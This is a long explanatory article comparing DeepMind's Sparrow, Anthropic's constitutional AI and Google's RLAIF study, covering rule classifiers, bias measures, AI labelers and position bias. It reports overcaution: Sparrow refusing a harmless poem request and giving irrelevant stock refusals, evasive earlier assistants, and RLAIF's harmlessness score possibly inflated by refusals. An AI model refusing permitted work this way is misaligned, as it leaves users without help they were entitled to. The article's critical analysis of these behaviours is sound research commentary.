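The researchers' second explanation is that they collected less data for these five rules, out of concern for the annotators. Their counts support this only in part. The medical advice rule, one of the five, had 1,168 ratings, more than the 1,013 for financial advice, which is not one of them. The rules against threats and sexual aggression had only 517 and 284 ratings, but they are not among the five either. Those two may have been easier to learn, because a threat is usually easier to recognise than a microaggression. A lack of data could still explain the failure on microaggressions, since that rule had 515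 ratings and only about 50 violations.

The third explanation, that many people who compared answers didn't know the rules, is the one that also helps explain the ablation result. The makeup of the annotator pool may also have mattered, though the researchers don't list it as a cause. About 81% of the annotators were white. Under the rule on microaggressions, annotators judge whether a statement subtly communicates bias against historically marginalised groups, and people outside those groups may be more likely to miss such bias.

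Averaging the rule scores may also have contributed to Sparrow's failures, because it gives any single rule little weight. This could explain the failures on legal and medical advice, but not the one on insults, which usually break several rules at once. It also doesn't explain why Sparrow improved on financial advice.

Sparrow also sometimes applied its rules too broadly. When asked for a short rhyming poem about AI, it declined, saying it was not human and not creative. When asked what "the lines on your palm" mean, it replied that it had no body. The probing test could not detect these mistakes because both replies follow the rules. The preference test could in principle, but its questions were mostly requests for facts. The team found no significant difference between Sparrow and the prompted baseline on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so the damage did not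 extend to general knowledge.

### Bias across many answers

A rule reward model evaluates one dialogue at a time, so it can't detect harm that is only visible across many dialogues. An agent could follow the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues call these harms distributional and tested for them with questions that have both a stereotyped and an unstereotyped answer.

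One set, Winogender, tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car", "she" is the mechanic, but a model that relies on stereotypes may pick the customer. The bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the model's accuracy on questions where the stereotype gives the right answer minus its accuracy on those where the stereotype gives the wrong one. The score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. On the harder questions in a similar set, Winobias, it was about 0.36 both before and after.

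Another set, BBQ, includes ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, where the text doesn't contain enough information and the right answer is "I don't know". Here the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. For these questions, the score is

bias = (share of questions the model answers wrongly) × (how far those answers lean towards the stereotype).

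Before reinforcement learning, the model correctly answered "I don't know" to 87% of the ambiguous questions, and afterwards to only 65%. The share of wrong answers rose from 13% to 35%. Dividing the scores by these shares shows how far the wrong answers leaned towards stereotypes, which was about 0.38 before and 0.29 after. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the score increased because the model answered more often, rather than because its answers leaned further towards stereotypes. The model may have answered more often because annotators preferred a definite answer to "I don't know", and the preference reward then taught it to avoid saying "I don't know".

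These scores do not directly measure what a user would have seen, because the researchers first showed the prompted model five questions with correct answers. Without those examples, it declined to answer any BBQ question. Even so, a method that reduced violations of the written rules made the model worse on a related problem that no rule could describe.

### Adding more rules

The gaps in the list suggest that a deployed agent would need many more rules. Hundreds of rules would require further work on the classifier, and Glaese and colleagues also saw a limit on how many rules people could check. More specific rules seem easier to apply, but a person can keep only a few in mind at once. If each person checked five rules and each rule needed two ratings, checking one dialogue against 100 rules would take 40 people. The team normally avoided this by rating each dialogue for only one or a few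 rules, which meant they didn't know whether it broke any of the others.

Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health, argued more broadly in VentureBeat that fixed rules miss rare and sensitive cases and go out of date. He preferred a system that learns its rules and adjusts them automatically. That would remove some of the manual work, but people would lose the ability to read the rules and argue about them, which is one of the main attractions of Sparrow's approach.

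### What became of Sparrow

DeepMind presented Sparrow in September 2022 as a research model and did not let the public use it. Geoffrey Irving told VentureBeat that the company held it back because of "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". When asked whether it might end up in a general assistant or a more specialised product, he said DeepMind was "not close to there".

ChatGPT appeared two months later and put Google under pressure to respond. In January 2023, Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow some time that year. DeepMind was delaying the release to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. Sparrow could already quote web pages, so this presumably meant making the feature more reliable. In February, Hassabis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that a competitor to ChatGPT might start as a beta version, but he would not give a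 date and did not mention Sparrow by name (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). By March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that Sparrow would be "released more widely" that year, citing the TIME interview, although TIME had described only a plan under consideration.

DeepMind did not release Sparrow publicly and does not appear to have announced the private beta. Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public in March 2023, ran on LaMDA.

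## How does Sparrow differ from constitutional AI?

Twelve weeks after DeepMind announced Sparrow, Anthropic published constitutional AI, which also starts from written rules. The company's researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label any harmful answers. They began with a model trained by RLHF only to be helpful. It often complied with harmful requests, so they had it correct its own answers.

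### Critique and revision

Bai and colleagues illustrate the first stage with a user who wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which the researchers made up. In the same conversation, they ask the model to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the new version, the model strongly advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.

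The resulting training example contains only the user's question and the rewritten answer. It leaves out the first answer and the critique, so a model that imitates it learns to give the better answer straight away.

Each principle at this stage paired a request for a critique with a request for a revision. The researchers wrote 16 of these pairs and drew one at random for each round, with four rounds per prompt. Of the 182,831 hostile prompts, crowdworkers had written 42,496 while trying to provoke earlier models, and a language model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, adding the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts so that the new model would stay useful.

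The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. By the fourth round, the answer already discourages theft and suggests food banks, but the critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and for large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That benefit is doubtful if the revision is good even when the critique is wrong.

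### Comparisons by a principle

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each hostile prompt. For the wifi question, these might be a curt refusal and a refusal with an explanation. A separate pretrained model, the feedback model, received the conversation, both answers and a principle. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This stage also had 16 principles, and the researchers again drew one at random for each pair.

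The label was a probability. Suppose the feedback model gives the letter A a probability of 0.6 and the letter B 0.2. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model then fits this label best when

σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.75, so r(A) − r(B) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

A label of 1 for A would instead keep pushing the scores apart. The probabilities gave much better results than all-or-nothing labels, probably because they were fairly well calibrated. For example, when the feedback model gave an answer a 75% probability, that answer was correct about 75% of the time.

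In another version, the helpful RLHF model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The reasoning usually committed it to one answer, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, which reduced the largest target difference between two scores to about 0.4. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

The feedback model supplied 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both, so about 57% of its labels came from the feedback model. They then ran reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

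### Testing the AI labeler

Before relying on a model's judgement, the researchers tested it on 438 questions. Each was a conversation with two possible responses, and the researchers had decided which was better. They had written 221 for an earlier project, but models could now answer well over 90% of those correctly. The other 217 were harder and dealt mostly with subtle harms. In some, the wrong choice was an evasive answer and the right one was both harmless and helpful.

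Bai and colleagues compared language models that answered these as multiple-choice questions with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. They present the results in a graph without exact figures. Reasoning step by step helped the larger language models considerably, and averaging five attempts helped a little more. The best language models approached the reward models' performance, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match it.

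This was encouraging, but the test measured agreement with Anthropic's own researchers, who also wrote the principles. It may also have been slightly unfair to the reward models, because the crowdworkers who provided Anthropic's harmlessness labels had often rewarded evasive answers, which counted as mistakes on some of the new questions.

### Results against RLHF

For the main evaluation, crowdworkers talked with the models and chose between two models' responses at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. The researchers converted these comparisons into Elo scores, which are ratings used in chess. The difference between two scores predicts how often one side wins.

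At 52 billion parameters, the model trained with both stages of constitutional AI was significantly more harmless than two RLHF models, one trained on human labels for helpfulness alone and the other on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This gain came without a large loss of helpfulness. After only the first stage, fine-tuning on revisions, the model was still more harmful than the RLHF model trained on both kinds of label.

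The constitutional and RLHF models differed in more than the source of their labels, so the evaluation doesn't show that AI labels were better than human ones. When Anthropic collected its human harmlessness labels, it had not told crowdworkers to penalise evasive answers. For the new evaluation, it told them to prefer an answer that explained its objections whenever two answers were equally harmless. The RLHF model had therefore learned to give answers that crowdworkers were now told to rate lower. The constitutional model also began reinforcement learning from the version fine-tuned on revisions, while the RLHF models began from a plain pretrained model.

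Another measurement is less sensitive to evasiveness. The researchers took 64 hostile prompts, generated 256 responses to each, and scored them with a model trained to predict how harmful crowdworkers would find a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4. The RLHF model trained with harmlessness labels and the constitutional models all became less harmful during training, while the purely helpful model became more harmful. Bai and colleagues warn that individual crowdworkers may use the scale differently. Even so, the result supports the more modest conclusion that training with AI labels can make a model less harmful without any human harm labels.

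Some overtrained models became harsh towards users or ended most answers to hostile prompts with phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy and accusatory answers, and the models' behaviour seemed to improve.

### The two systems side by side

| | Sparrow | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the standard? | DeepMind researchers wrote 23 rules, drawing on research about harmful language and on a legal expert | Anthropic researchers wrote 16 principles for revision and 16 for comparison, in an ad hoc way |
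| Who judged harm? | Annotators rated whether a dialogue broke a rule | A language model picked the less harmful of two answers |
| What had the judge model learned from? | Chinchilla's pretraining, then human ratings of rule violations | Pretraining, plus a few worked examples in the prompt; the version that reasoned first had also learned from human helpfulness labels |
| How many human harm labels did training need? | About 27,500 ratings, including about 16,400 on the rules that DeepMind classed as harm rules | None, although crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the hostile prompts |
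| What must developers redo when a rule changes? | Collect new ratings, then retrain the classifier and the policy | Generate new AI labels, then retrain the reward model and the policy; revisions too if those principles change |
| How should the model refuse? | Decline specific medical, legal or financial advice, but answer general questions | Engage with the request and explain any objection |

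Sparrow's rules are much narrower than Anthropic's principles. None of the 16 principles for comparing answers mentions medical advice, financial advice or pretending to be human. Most are instructions, in slightly different words, to choose the less harmful or more ethical answer. Mu and colleagues object that such general wording leaves the model a lot of discretion over what counts as harmful.

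In one of Anthropic's sample answers, its model said, "Personally, I think plastic straws are pretty wasteful", which would have broken Sparrow's rule against claiming opinions. In another, it told a user with a violent husband, "I'm here to support you", which might have broken Sparrow's rule against building a relationship with the user. Neither answer is harmful in the ordinary sense, so a judge applying a general principle had little reason to reject either.

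Anthropic's researchers also found that using more principles for revision had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. The two teams measured different things, so this doesn't necessarily contradict DeepMind's finding that specific rules work better than a general one. DeepMind tested how well people and classifiers detected violations of particular rules. Anthropic used a single harmlessness score, which would hardly change if a model stopped giving financial advice. Anthropic's researchers still expected more principles to make the revisions more varied, which would help in the second stage.

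Unlike Sparrow, constitutional AI has no separate score for each principle. The reward model was trained on all the labels together, so, as with LaMDA, a low score doesn't show which part of the standard a response failed.

Constitutional AI is much easier to change than Sparrow. When Anthropic's models became preachy, its researchers could edit a sentence in the constitution and generate new labels. If DeepMind had wanted to add a rule against encouraging theft, its annotators would have had to try to get Sparrow to break it and then rate the results. Judging by the existing rules, even a modest addition could have required several hundred ratings. New AI labels still take computing time, though, and a badly edited principle could spoil thousands of them before anyone noticed.

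The two teams had different ideas of a good refusal. Anthropic's earlier RLHF assistant had declined to answer "What is the best career path if you're a woman?", and Bai and colleagues wanted to eliminate such replies. They report that the constitutional model was "virtually never evasive". Sparrow's rules, by contrast, required some refusals. In one conversation, a user who had felt sad for weeks asked Sparrow whether they were depressed. It said it was not a doctor, then added that it was trained not to have opinions on political, social or religious issues. This irrelevant stock phrase came from its prompt, and is the sort of canned reply that Anthropic was trying to eliminate. When the user asked about the symptoms of depression instead, Sparrow listed them, because its rule on medical advice allows general questions.

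### Was Sparrow already AI feedback?

Sparrow could reasonably be considered a form of constitutional AI. During reinforcement learning, a language model read a dialogue and a written rule, and its verdict was used to update the policy. No person had read the reply being judged, because the policy had just generated it. Anthropic's feedback model likewise read a conversation and a principle, and answered with a single letter. The two methods look very similar if we compare only their inputs and outputs.

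Sparrow's rule classifier and Anthropic's feedback model learned to judge responses in different ways. Sparrow's classifier was trained on annotators' judgments of whether a response broke a rule, so if annotators had consistently treated mild sarcasm as an insult, the classifier would have learned to do so too. Like any RLHF reward model, it predicted what annotators would say, and the written rule made those predictions more specific. Anthropic's feedback model was not trained on such ratings. It would have applied whatever idea of an insult it had picked up from its pretraining text, guided by the principle and the examples in the prompt.

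The yes-or-no format doesn't settle the matter either. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a recent safety classifier, uses a format close to Sparrow's. The classifier receives a text and a question such as whether the text promotes violence, and its score is

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no". Developers could train such a classifier on answers from people, from another model or from both, and the formula would be the same.

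Taking its reward from a model doesn't make Sparrow an example of AI feedback, since InstructGPT would then be one too. Bai and colleagues remark that RLHF already takes its reward from a model in a passage about using AI to make human supervision go further, which is a matter of degree. They say that RLHF has "in a certain sense" taken a step in this direction, but immediately add that it typically needs tens of thousands of human labels. They wanted to see what happened with only about ten principles. Sparrow used tens of thousands of human ratings and comparisons, so by that measure it belongs with RLHF.

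Sparrow and constitutional AI both trained a policy against a reward model, but they differed in who supplied the labels for that model. Sparrow's labels came from people. Anthropic used human labels for helpfulness and model-generated labels for harmlessness, so constitutional AI relied only partly on AI feedback.

DeepMind could have trained Sparrow on AI feedback with a small change. It could have asked Chinchilla the same yes-or-no question without training it on any ratings, and used the answers as a reward. It is hard to say whether those answers would have been good enough. In later work on rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues tested grading models of four sizes against 518 responses that researchers had labelled by hand. Average accuracy was about 44% for the smallest model and 94% for the largest. A weak grading model would have given Sparrow a very noisy reward, so collecting human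 ratings was a sensible choice in 2022.

Later researchers have classified Sparrow in different ways. Mu and colleagues call it a human feedback method and contrast it with their own use of AI feedback. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) groups Sparrow with OpenAI's method as "rule-based approaches" and discusses constitutional AI separately. That grouping makes sense for a discussion of written rules, but people did the judging in Sparrow, while a model did it in OpenAI's method.

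### Questions written by a model

Models did write some of the inputs used to train Sparrow, namely Chinchilla's hostile questions and the user's side of the practice conversations. A hostile question gives the policy something to respond to, but it doesn't indicate which response is better.

In Anthropic's experiments, a model wrote 140,335 hostile prompts for the first stage, then another 491,142 hostile prompts and 474,300 ordinary ones for reinforcement learning. The researchers used the same prompts for their RLHF models to make the comparison fairer. If model-written prompts were enough to make a method AI feedback, the RLHF baseline would also have been AI feedback, and the experiment would have had no human-feedback model to compare against.

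One part of Sparrow's self-play did involve a judgement, because only statements with a high enough reward went into later practice conversations. But that reward came from models trained on human labels.

In constitutional AI, a model wrote revised answers, and the policy learned to imitate them. The requests for critique and revision determined what those answers should avoid. The model's revisions therefore defined what a good answer looked like, unlike the questions Chinchilla wrote for Sparrow.

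### Rules outside the training data

The case for describing Sparrow's method as AI feedback would be stronger if its classifier had applied rules for which it had no human ratings. With a new rule such as "Do not reveal anyone's home address", the classifier would have had no human judgments to reproduce. It would have had to rely on what Chinchilla had learned about addresses and privacy, and on its own training on other rules.

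Glaese and colleagues did not test this, since every rule in their evaluations also appeared in the classifier's training data. They could have done so without collecting new data, by training on 22 rules and checking the classifier against the ratings for the remaining one. A classifier that had learned to recognise threats and harassment would probably do well on insults, but that would be little evidence of how it would handle a rule on a new subject. Reversing a familiar rule, for example by requiring the agent to give a diagnosis, would be more revealing, because a classifier that had merely learned to associate the word "medical" with certain conversations would get it wrong.

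Later research suggests that the ability can't be taken for granted. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about matters such as tone, structure and logic. They trained a reward model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. Four AI models supplied the reference rankings, and people checked those used in the test. Before this training, the underlying model, Qwen3-8B, ordered 71.3% of response pairs correctly. Reinforcement learning, with rewards for accurate rankings, raised this to 81.9%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data instead lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 62.3%. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model had memorised its examples.

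Supervised fine-tuning is closer to what DeepMind did, and DeepMind had only 23 rules, so this is a bad sign for Sparrow. But the comparison isn't exact, because Qwen3-8B could already follow instructions and could lose that ability, whereas Chinchilla was only pretrained and might have gained from even a narrow set of rules. Ranking several responses by style is also a different task from deciding whether one dialogue contains legal advice.

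*UniGuard* (2026) shows more directly how limited the benefit of training on written policies can be. Adding such policies to the training data of a small safety classifier, with 0.6 billion parameters, raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test with policies from the same domain but hardly changed its scores on two other tests. A Sparrow-style classifier might similarly handle a new rule about tax advice, which resembles its rule on financial advice, but do badly on one about privacy.

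More capable models can do better without any training on the new rule. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system that looks up a written policy and debates how it applies. When researchers replaced its safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism, it classified edits with 90% accuracy, compared with 86% for OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-oss-20b. If a model can apply an unfamiliar policy this well, developers may need human ratings mainly to check its judgments, whereas Sparrow's team needed them to train the classifier.

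## What did Google's 2023 comparison of AI and human feedback find?

Anthropic's comparison of constitutional AI with RLHF changed several things at once, so it could not show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. In September 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google posted *RLAIF*, a study that tried to change only the labels. They acknowledged that Anthropic had beaten supervised fine-tuning with a mix of human and AI labels plus self-revision. But Anthropic had not directly compared the two kinds of feedback, so it was still unclear whether AI feedback could replace human feedback.

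The first version of the study covered only the summarisation of Reddit posts. Later versions added two dialogue tasks, a test with a much smaller AI labeler, and direct RLAIF, in which the labeler scores responses during training. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) presented the work at ICML as *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their first research question was "Can RLAIF replace RLHF?", and they answered yes with fair confidence for these three tasks.

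### The same pairs with different labels

The researchers used three existing datasets in which people had chosen between two responses. They had a model label the same pairs, then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. The rest of the training was nearly identical, so any difference between the final policies should come mainly from the labels.

For summarisation, Google's researchers used Reddit posts to which the posters had added a short summary, along with about 92,000 pairs of summaries that OpenAI's annotators had compared. For the two dialogue tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness, they used preference data from Anthropic's April 2022 RLHF work, with over 40,000 training pairs for each task.

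All the models came from PaLM 2, Google's main family of language models at the time. The AI labeler was PaLM 2 Large, which Google had trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. The policies and reward models were versions of the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The SFT baselines were also Extra-Small models, one trained to imitate the Reddit authors' own summaries and the other, used for dialogue, given general instruction training.

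The team used a version of REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than the proximal policy optimization that OpenAI had used. The reward had a weight of 0.95, and the usual penalty for drifting from the SFT model had the remaining 0.05.

Human raters then evaluated the finished policies. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked responses from three policies side by side, without ties. For harmless dialogue, they rated each response separately as harmless or harmful, because many responses were equally safe and hard to rank. Across all experiments, the team created about 2,000 sets of three responses, and three people rated each set. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 means identical rankings.

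The study didn't fully separate human and AI feedback. To choose the final version of each policy, including the RLHF policies, the researchers picked four candidates with high rewards, had a language model compare their summaries with the baseline's, and read roughly a dozen examples themselves. An AI judge therefore had some influence on both sides of the comparison, which may have made the policies slightly more alike.

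### How the labeler chose a response

In the simplest prompt for summaries, the researchers told PaLM 2 Large that it was an expert rater and asked it to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. In a detailed version, which resembled the instructions human annotators might receive, they defined four qualities (coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality) and asked which summary best met them. They could also add worked examples to either version.

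The researchers could also have the labeling model reason before choosing. To do this, they ended the prompt with a request to explain which summary was better, and the model wrote a rationale. They then added the rationale to the original prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and sent everything to the model again.

The label came from the probabilities that the labeling model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token, rescaled to add up to 1. Since the order of the two responses can affect the choice, the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose the labeling model gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The label for A is then (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65, and B gets 0.35. As in Anthropic's method, the researchers trained the reward model on these probabilities and not just on the winner. The reward model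 would fit this label best if it scored A about 0.62 points higher than B.

The harmlessness prompt contained two examples, one about embezzling money and one about ransomware, but no list of principles. The labeler had to pick the more harmful of two responses, and the other counted as preferred. The helpfulness prompt was also brief and had no examples. The labeler had to reason first and then choose the "most helpful and honest response". The detailed summary prompt came closest to a written standard, but it described good summaries in general terms and did not set rules like Sparrow's.

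The researchers chose the prompts by measuring labeler agreement, the share of pairs on which the AI labeler picked the same response as people. They used about 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task.

| Task | Agreement with the bare request | Agreement with the best prompt | What the best prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76.1% | 78.0% | Detailed definitions and reasoning |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 69.1% | Reasoning |
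| Harmless dialogue | 69.4% | 72.1% | Two examples |

Worked examples helped only with harmlessness. For summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The researchers doubted that bad examples were the cause. They tried ten different examples, one at a time, with the bare request, and none gave better agreement than using no example. They suggested that the model may already have understood the task well enough for examples to distract it.

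Averaging over 16 randomly varied rationales per pair also lowered agreement on summaries, from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. Anthropic, by contrast, had found a small benefit from averaging five attempts. The difference might come from the tasks or the models. In one of the Google examples, a rationale written with more randomness attributed a problem with a detail about a parasite to the wrong summary.

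Lee and colleagues describe RLAIF as an alternative that does not depend on human annotation. They did not need humans to label the training data, but they did need several thousand human choices per task to find the best prompts. Those prompts raised agreement with human choices by only one to three percentage points, so a developer without human labels could probably have used the basic prompt with little loss.

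### Results against human feedback

Raters clearly preferred both RLAIF and RLHF to the SFT baseline, and hardly distinguished between the two. The harmlessness results favoured RLAIF.

| Measure | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
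| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. Elsewhere in the study, the difference between win rates of 71% and 68% just missed significance (p = 0.07). A real difference of two or three points between RLAIF and RLHF could therefore have gone undetected, although it would be small compared with the improvement over the baseline.

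The length correction matters most for summaries. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, compared with 132 for the baseline, and people tend to prefer longer summaries because they can include more. To estimate how much of the preference came from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression of the form

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b × length of A / length of B),

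and calculated its prediction for a length ratio of 1. RLAIF's win rate fell from 21 points above an even split to 9 points above it. More than half of its apparent advantage over the baseline was therefore associated with length, and RLHF lost about as much.

The correction is imperfect, as Lee and colleagues admit. It assumes that the regression has captured how length affects people's choices, and it can't separate padding from useful detail. In one example, the baseline's summary of a family argument mentioned only a secretly bought gaming computer and an angry mother who wanted it returned. The longer summaries also gave the price and asked who was right, as the post's title did, so some of the preference for longer summaries was probably deserved. But the RLAIF summary gave the computer's price as 7,000 kronor, which was roughly the price of the computer and the monitor together.

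The baseline for summaries was also fairly weak. It was trained to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, and raters preferred RLAIF and RLHF summaries to those users' own about 80% of the time. Beating the baseline is therefore weaker evidence of quality than beating a carefully written summary would be.

The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but neither RLAIF nor RLHF meaningfully improved on the baseline once they corrected for length. The three tasks in the main comparison are therefore ones where RLHF was already known to work or turned out to, and matching RLHF would mean little on a task where human labels don't help.

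Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed some possible differences. The RLHF policy's summaries sometimes included invented but plausible details, such as an age of 20 for a post's author, while the RLAIF policy's summaries sometimes contained run-on sentences. One sentence in the paper reverses the claim about invented details, but its example is an RLHF summary. They did not count how often either problem occurred.

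### What the harmlessness result measured

RLAIF's responses were rated harmless 88% of the time, a statistically significant lead over RLHF. This result calls for more caution than the study's others because the raters judged only whether a response was harmful, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%.

The study does not report how helpful the harmless policies were, so some of RLAIF's lead could come from more frequent refusals. The labeler's prompt may have encouraged them. In its example about embezzlement, the less harmful response is "I'm afraid that's not how it works, can you explain more?", which is evasive as well as harmless. Measuring both rule violations and preference, as DeepMind did for Sparrow, would have shown whether RLAIF was better overall or only more cautious.

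Noisy human labels could also explain the result. Anthropic's crowdworkers had largely decided for themselves what counted as harmful, while PaLM 2 Large judged every pair using the same short prompt. If the crowdworkers' inconsistencies were mostly random, they would have weakened the signal that the RLHF policy learned from. The study can't separate this explanation from the one about refusals.

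Lee and colleagues seem to have become more careful about this result. They wrote in an earlier abstract that RLAIF achieves "comparable or superior performance to RLHF", but the abstract published with the conference paper, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), includes only "comparable performance".

### How good the labels were

Liu, Shi and Sun describe RLAIF statistically as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response over another with an AI model's estimate of that probability. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimate is and how its errors affect the policy. The Google study measured both, and the results correspond less closely than one might expect.

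On summaries, larger AI labelers agreed with people more often. PaLM 2 Large agreed on 78.0% of pairs, PaLM 2 Small on 73.8% and PaLM 2 Extra-Small on 62.7%. Lee and colleagues compare the 78.0% with OpenAI's estimate that its human annotators agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. This comparison favors the AI labeler, because the researchers measured its agreement only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which are presumably easier, while the human figure was an estimate for the whole dataset.

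Raw agreement also includes lucky guesses. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If people and the labeler each choose the first response half the time, chance agreement is 50%. PaLM 2 Large's 78.0% agreement corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.56, and Extra-Small's 62.7% to 0.25. The human range of 73–77% becomes 0.46–0.54. The ranking stays the same, but the smallest labeler looks much weaker. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that the correction still matters for recent models. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons that includes ties, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for all 21 AI judges they tested.

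The weaknesses of the AI labels carried over to the reward models. The researchers tested each model on human choices that were not in its training data.

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 5.1 points |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 8.2 points |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 2.4 points |

The reward models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels on every task, by more than eight points on helpfulness. Yet raters liked the resulting helpful policies about equally, and the AI-trained reward model for harmlessness produced the more harmless policy. One likely reason is that the choices used to test accuracy came from the same datasets as the human training labels. A reward model could score well by learning preferences that those annotators shared, even if the people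 who later rated the policies didn't share them.

Another experiment shows how unreliable these measures can be. The researchers trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the labeler's prompt. The first used labels from the bare request, which had 76.1% agreement, and the second used labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning, which had 78.0%. Raters preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length, which suggests that a small gain in agreement can produce a noticeably better policy. But the first policy's reward model was more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.2%, so a developer who chose by reward model accuracy would have picked the worse policy. Lee and colleagues conclude that the best test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people to rate the result, though that is also the most expensive test.

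The researchers also tried combining human and AI labels for summaries. They had PaLM 2 Large compare new responses from the RLHF and SFT policies, then trained a reward model on these labels and an equal number of human ones. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for RLHF alone, but the difference was not significant. In a direct comparison of the two, raters preferred the combined policy 48% of the time.

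This was only one way to combine AI and human feedback. The AI labels were less accurate and made up half the data, which may have cancelled out the benefit of having more data. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could collect far more AI labels than human ones, or train with RLAIF first and then refine the policy with human feedback.

### Position bias

The researchers had to average over both orders because the labelers often preferred a response for its position in the prompt. They measured this bias by showing each pair of summaries in both orders and counting how often the labeler chose the same position twice. A labeler that judged only the content would never do this, because it would choose the same summary in either order.

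| Labeler | Chose the same position both times | Position it usually favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | Second (99%) |

If the researchers had shown each pair only once, more than half of Extra-Small's labels would have depended on the order of the responses. Some models favoured the first response and others the second, so a developer couldn't correct for the bias by assuming that all models favour the first.

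Averaging removes only some of the damage. Suppose a labeler would give A a probability of 73% if order had no effect, but strongly favours whichever response comes second. It might give A 5% when A comes first and 99% when it comes second. The average is 52%, which still favours A but is so close to a tie that the reward model will learn very little from it. Averaging prevents the reward model from learning a false preference, but it makes many labels uninformative.

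Position bias has since declined in the best models but has not disappeared. Norman and colleagues measured how often recent judges changed their verdict when the order of the responses was swapped. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test whose questions have objectively better answers. They also found that the overall rate at which judges chose the first response differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

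In that study, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the most consistent judges when the researchers repeated the same question. But repeating a question in the same order can't reveal position bias, because a judge that always favours one position will repeat its wrong answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a measure closer to that of Lee and colleagues. Across 1,120 pairs of answers, swapping the order led to inconsistent judgements in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Developers who use small models as labelers to save money still have good reason to ask about every pair twice, once in each order.

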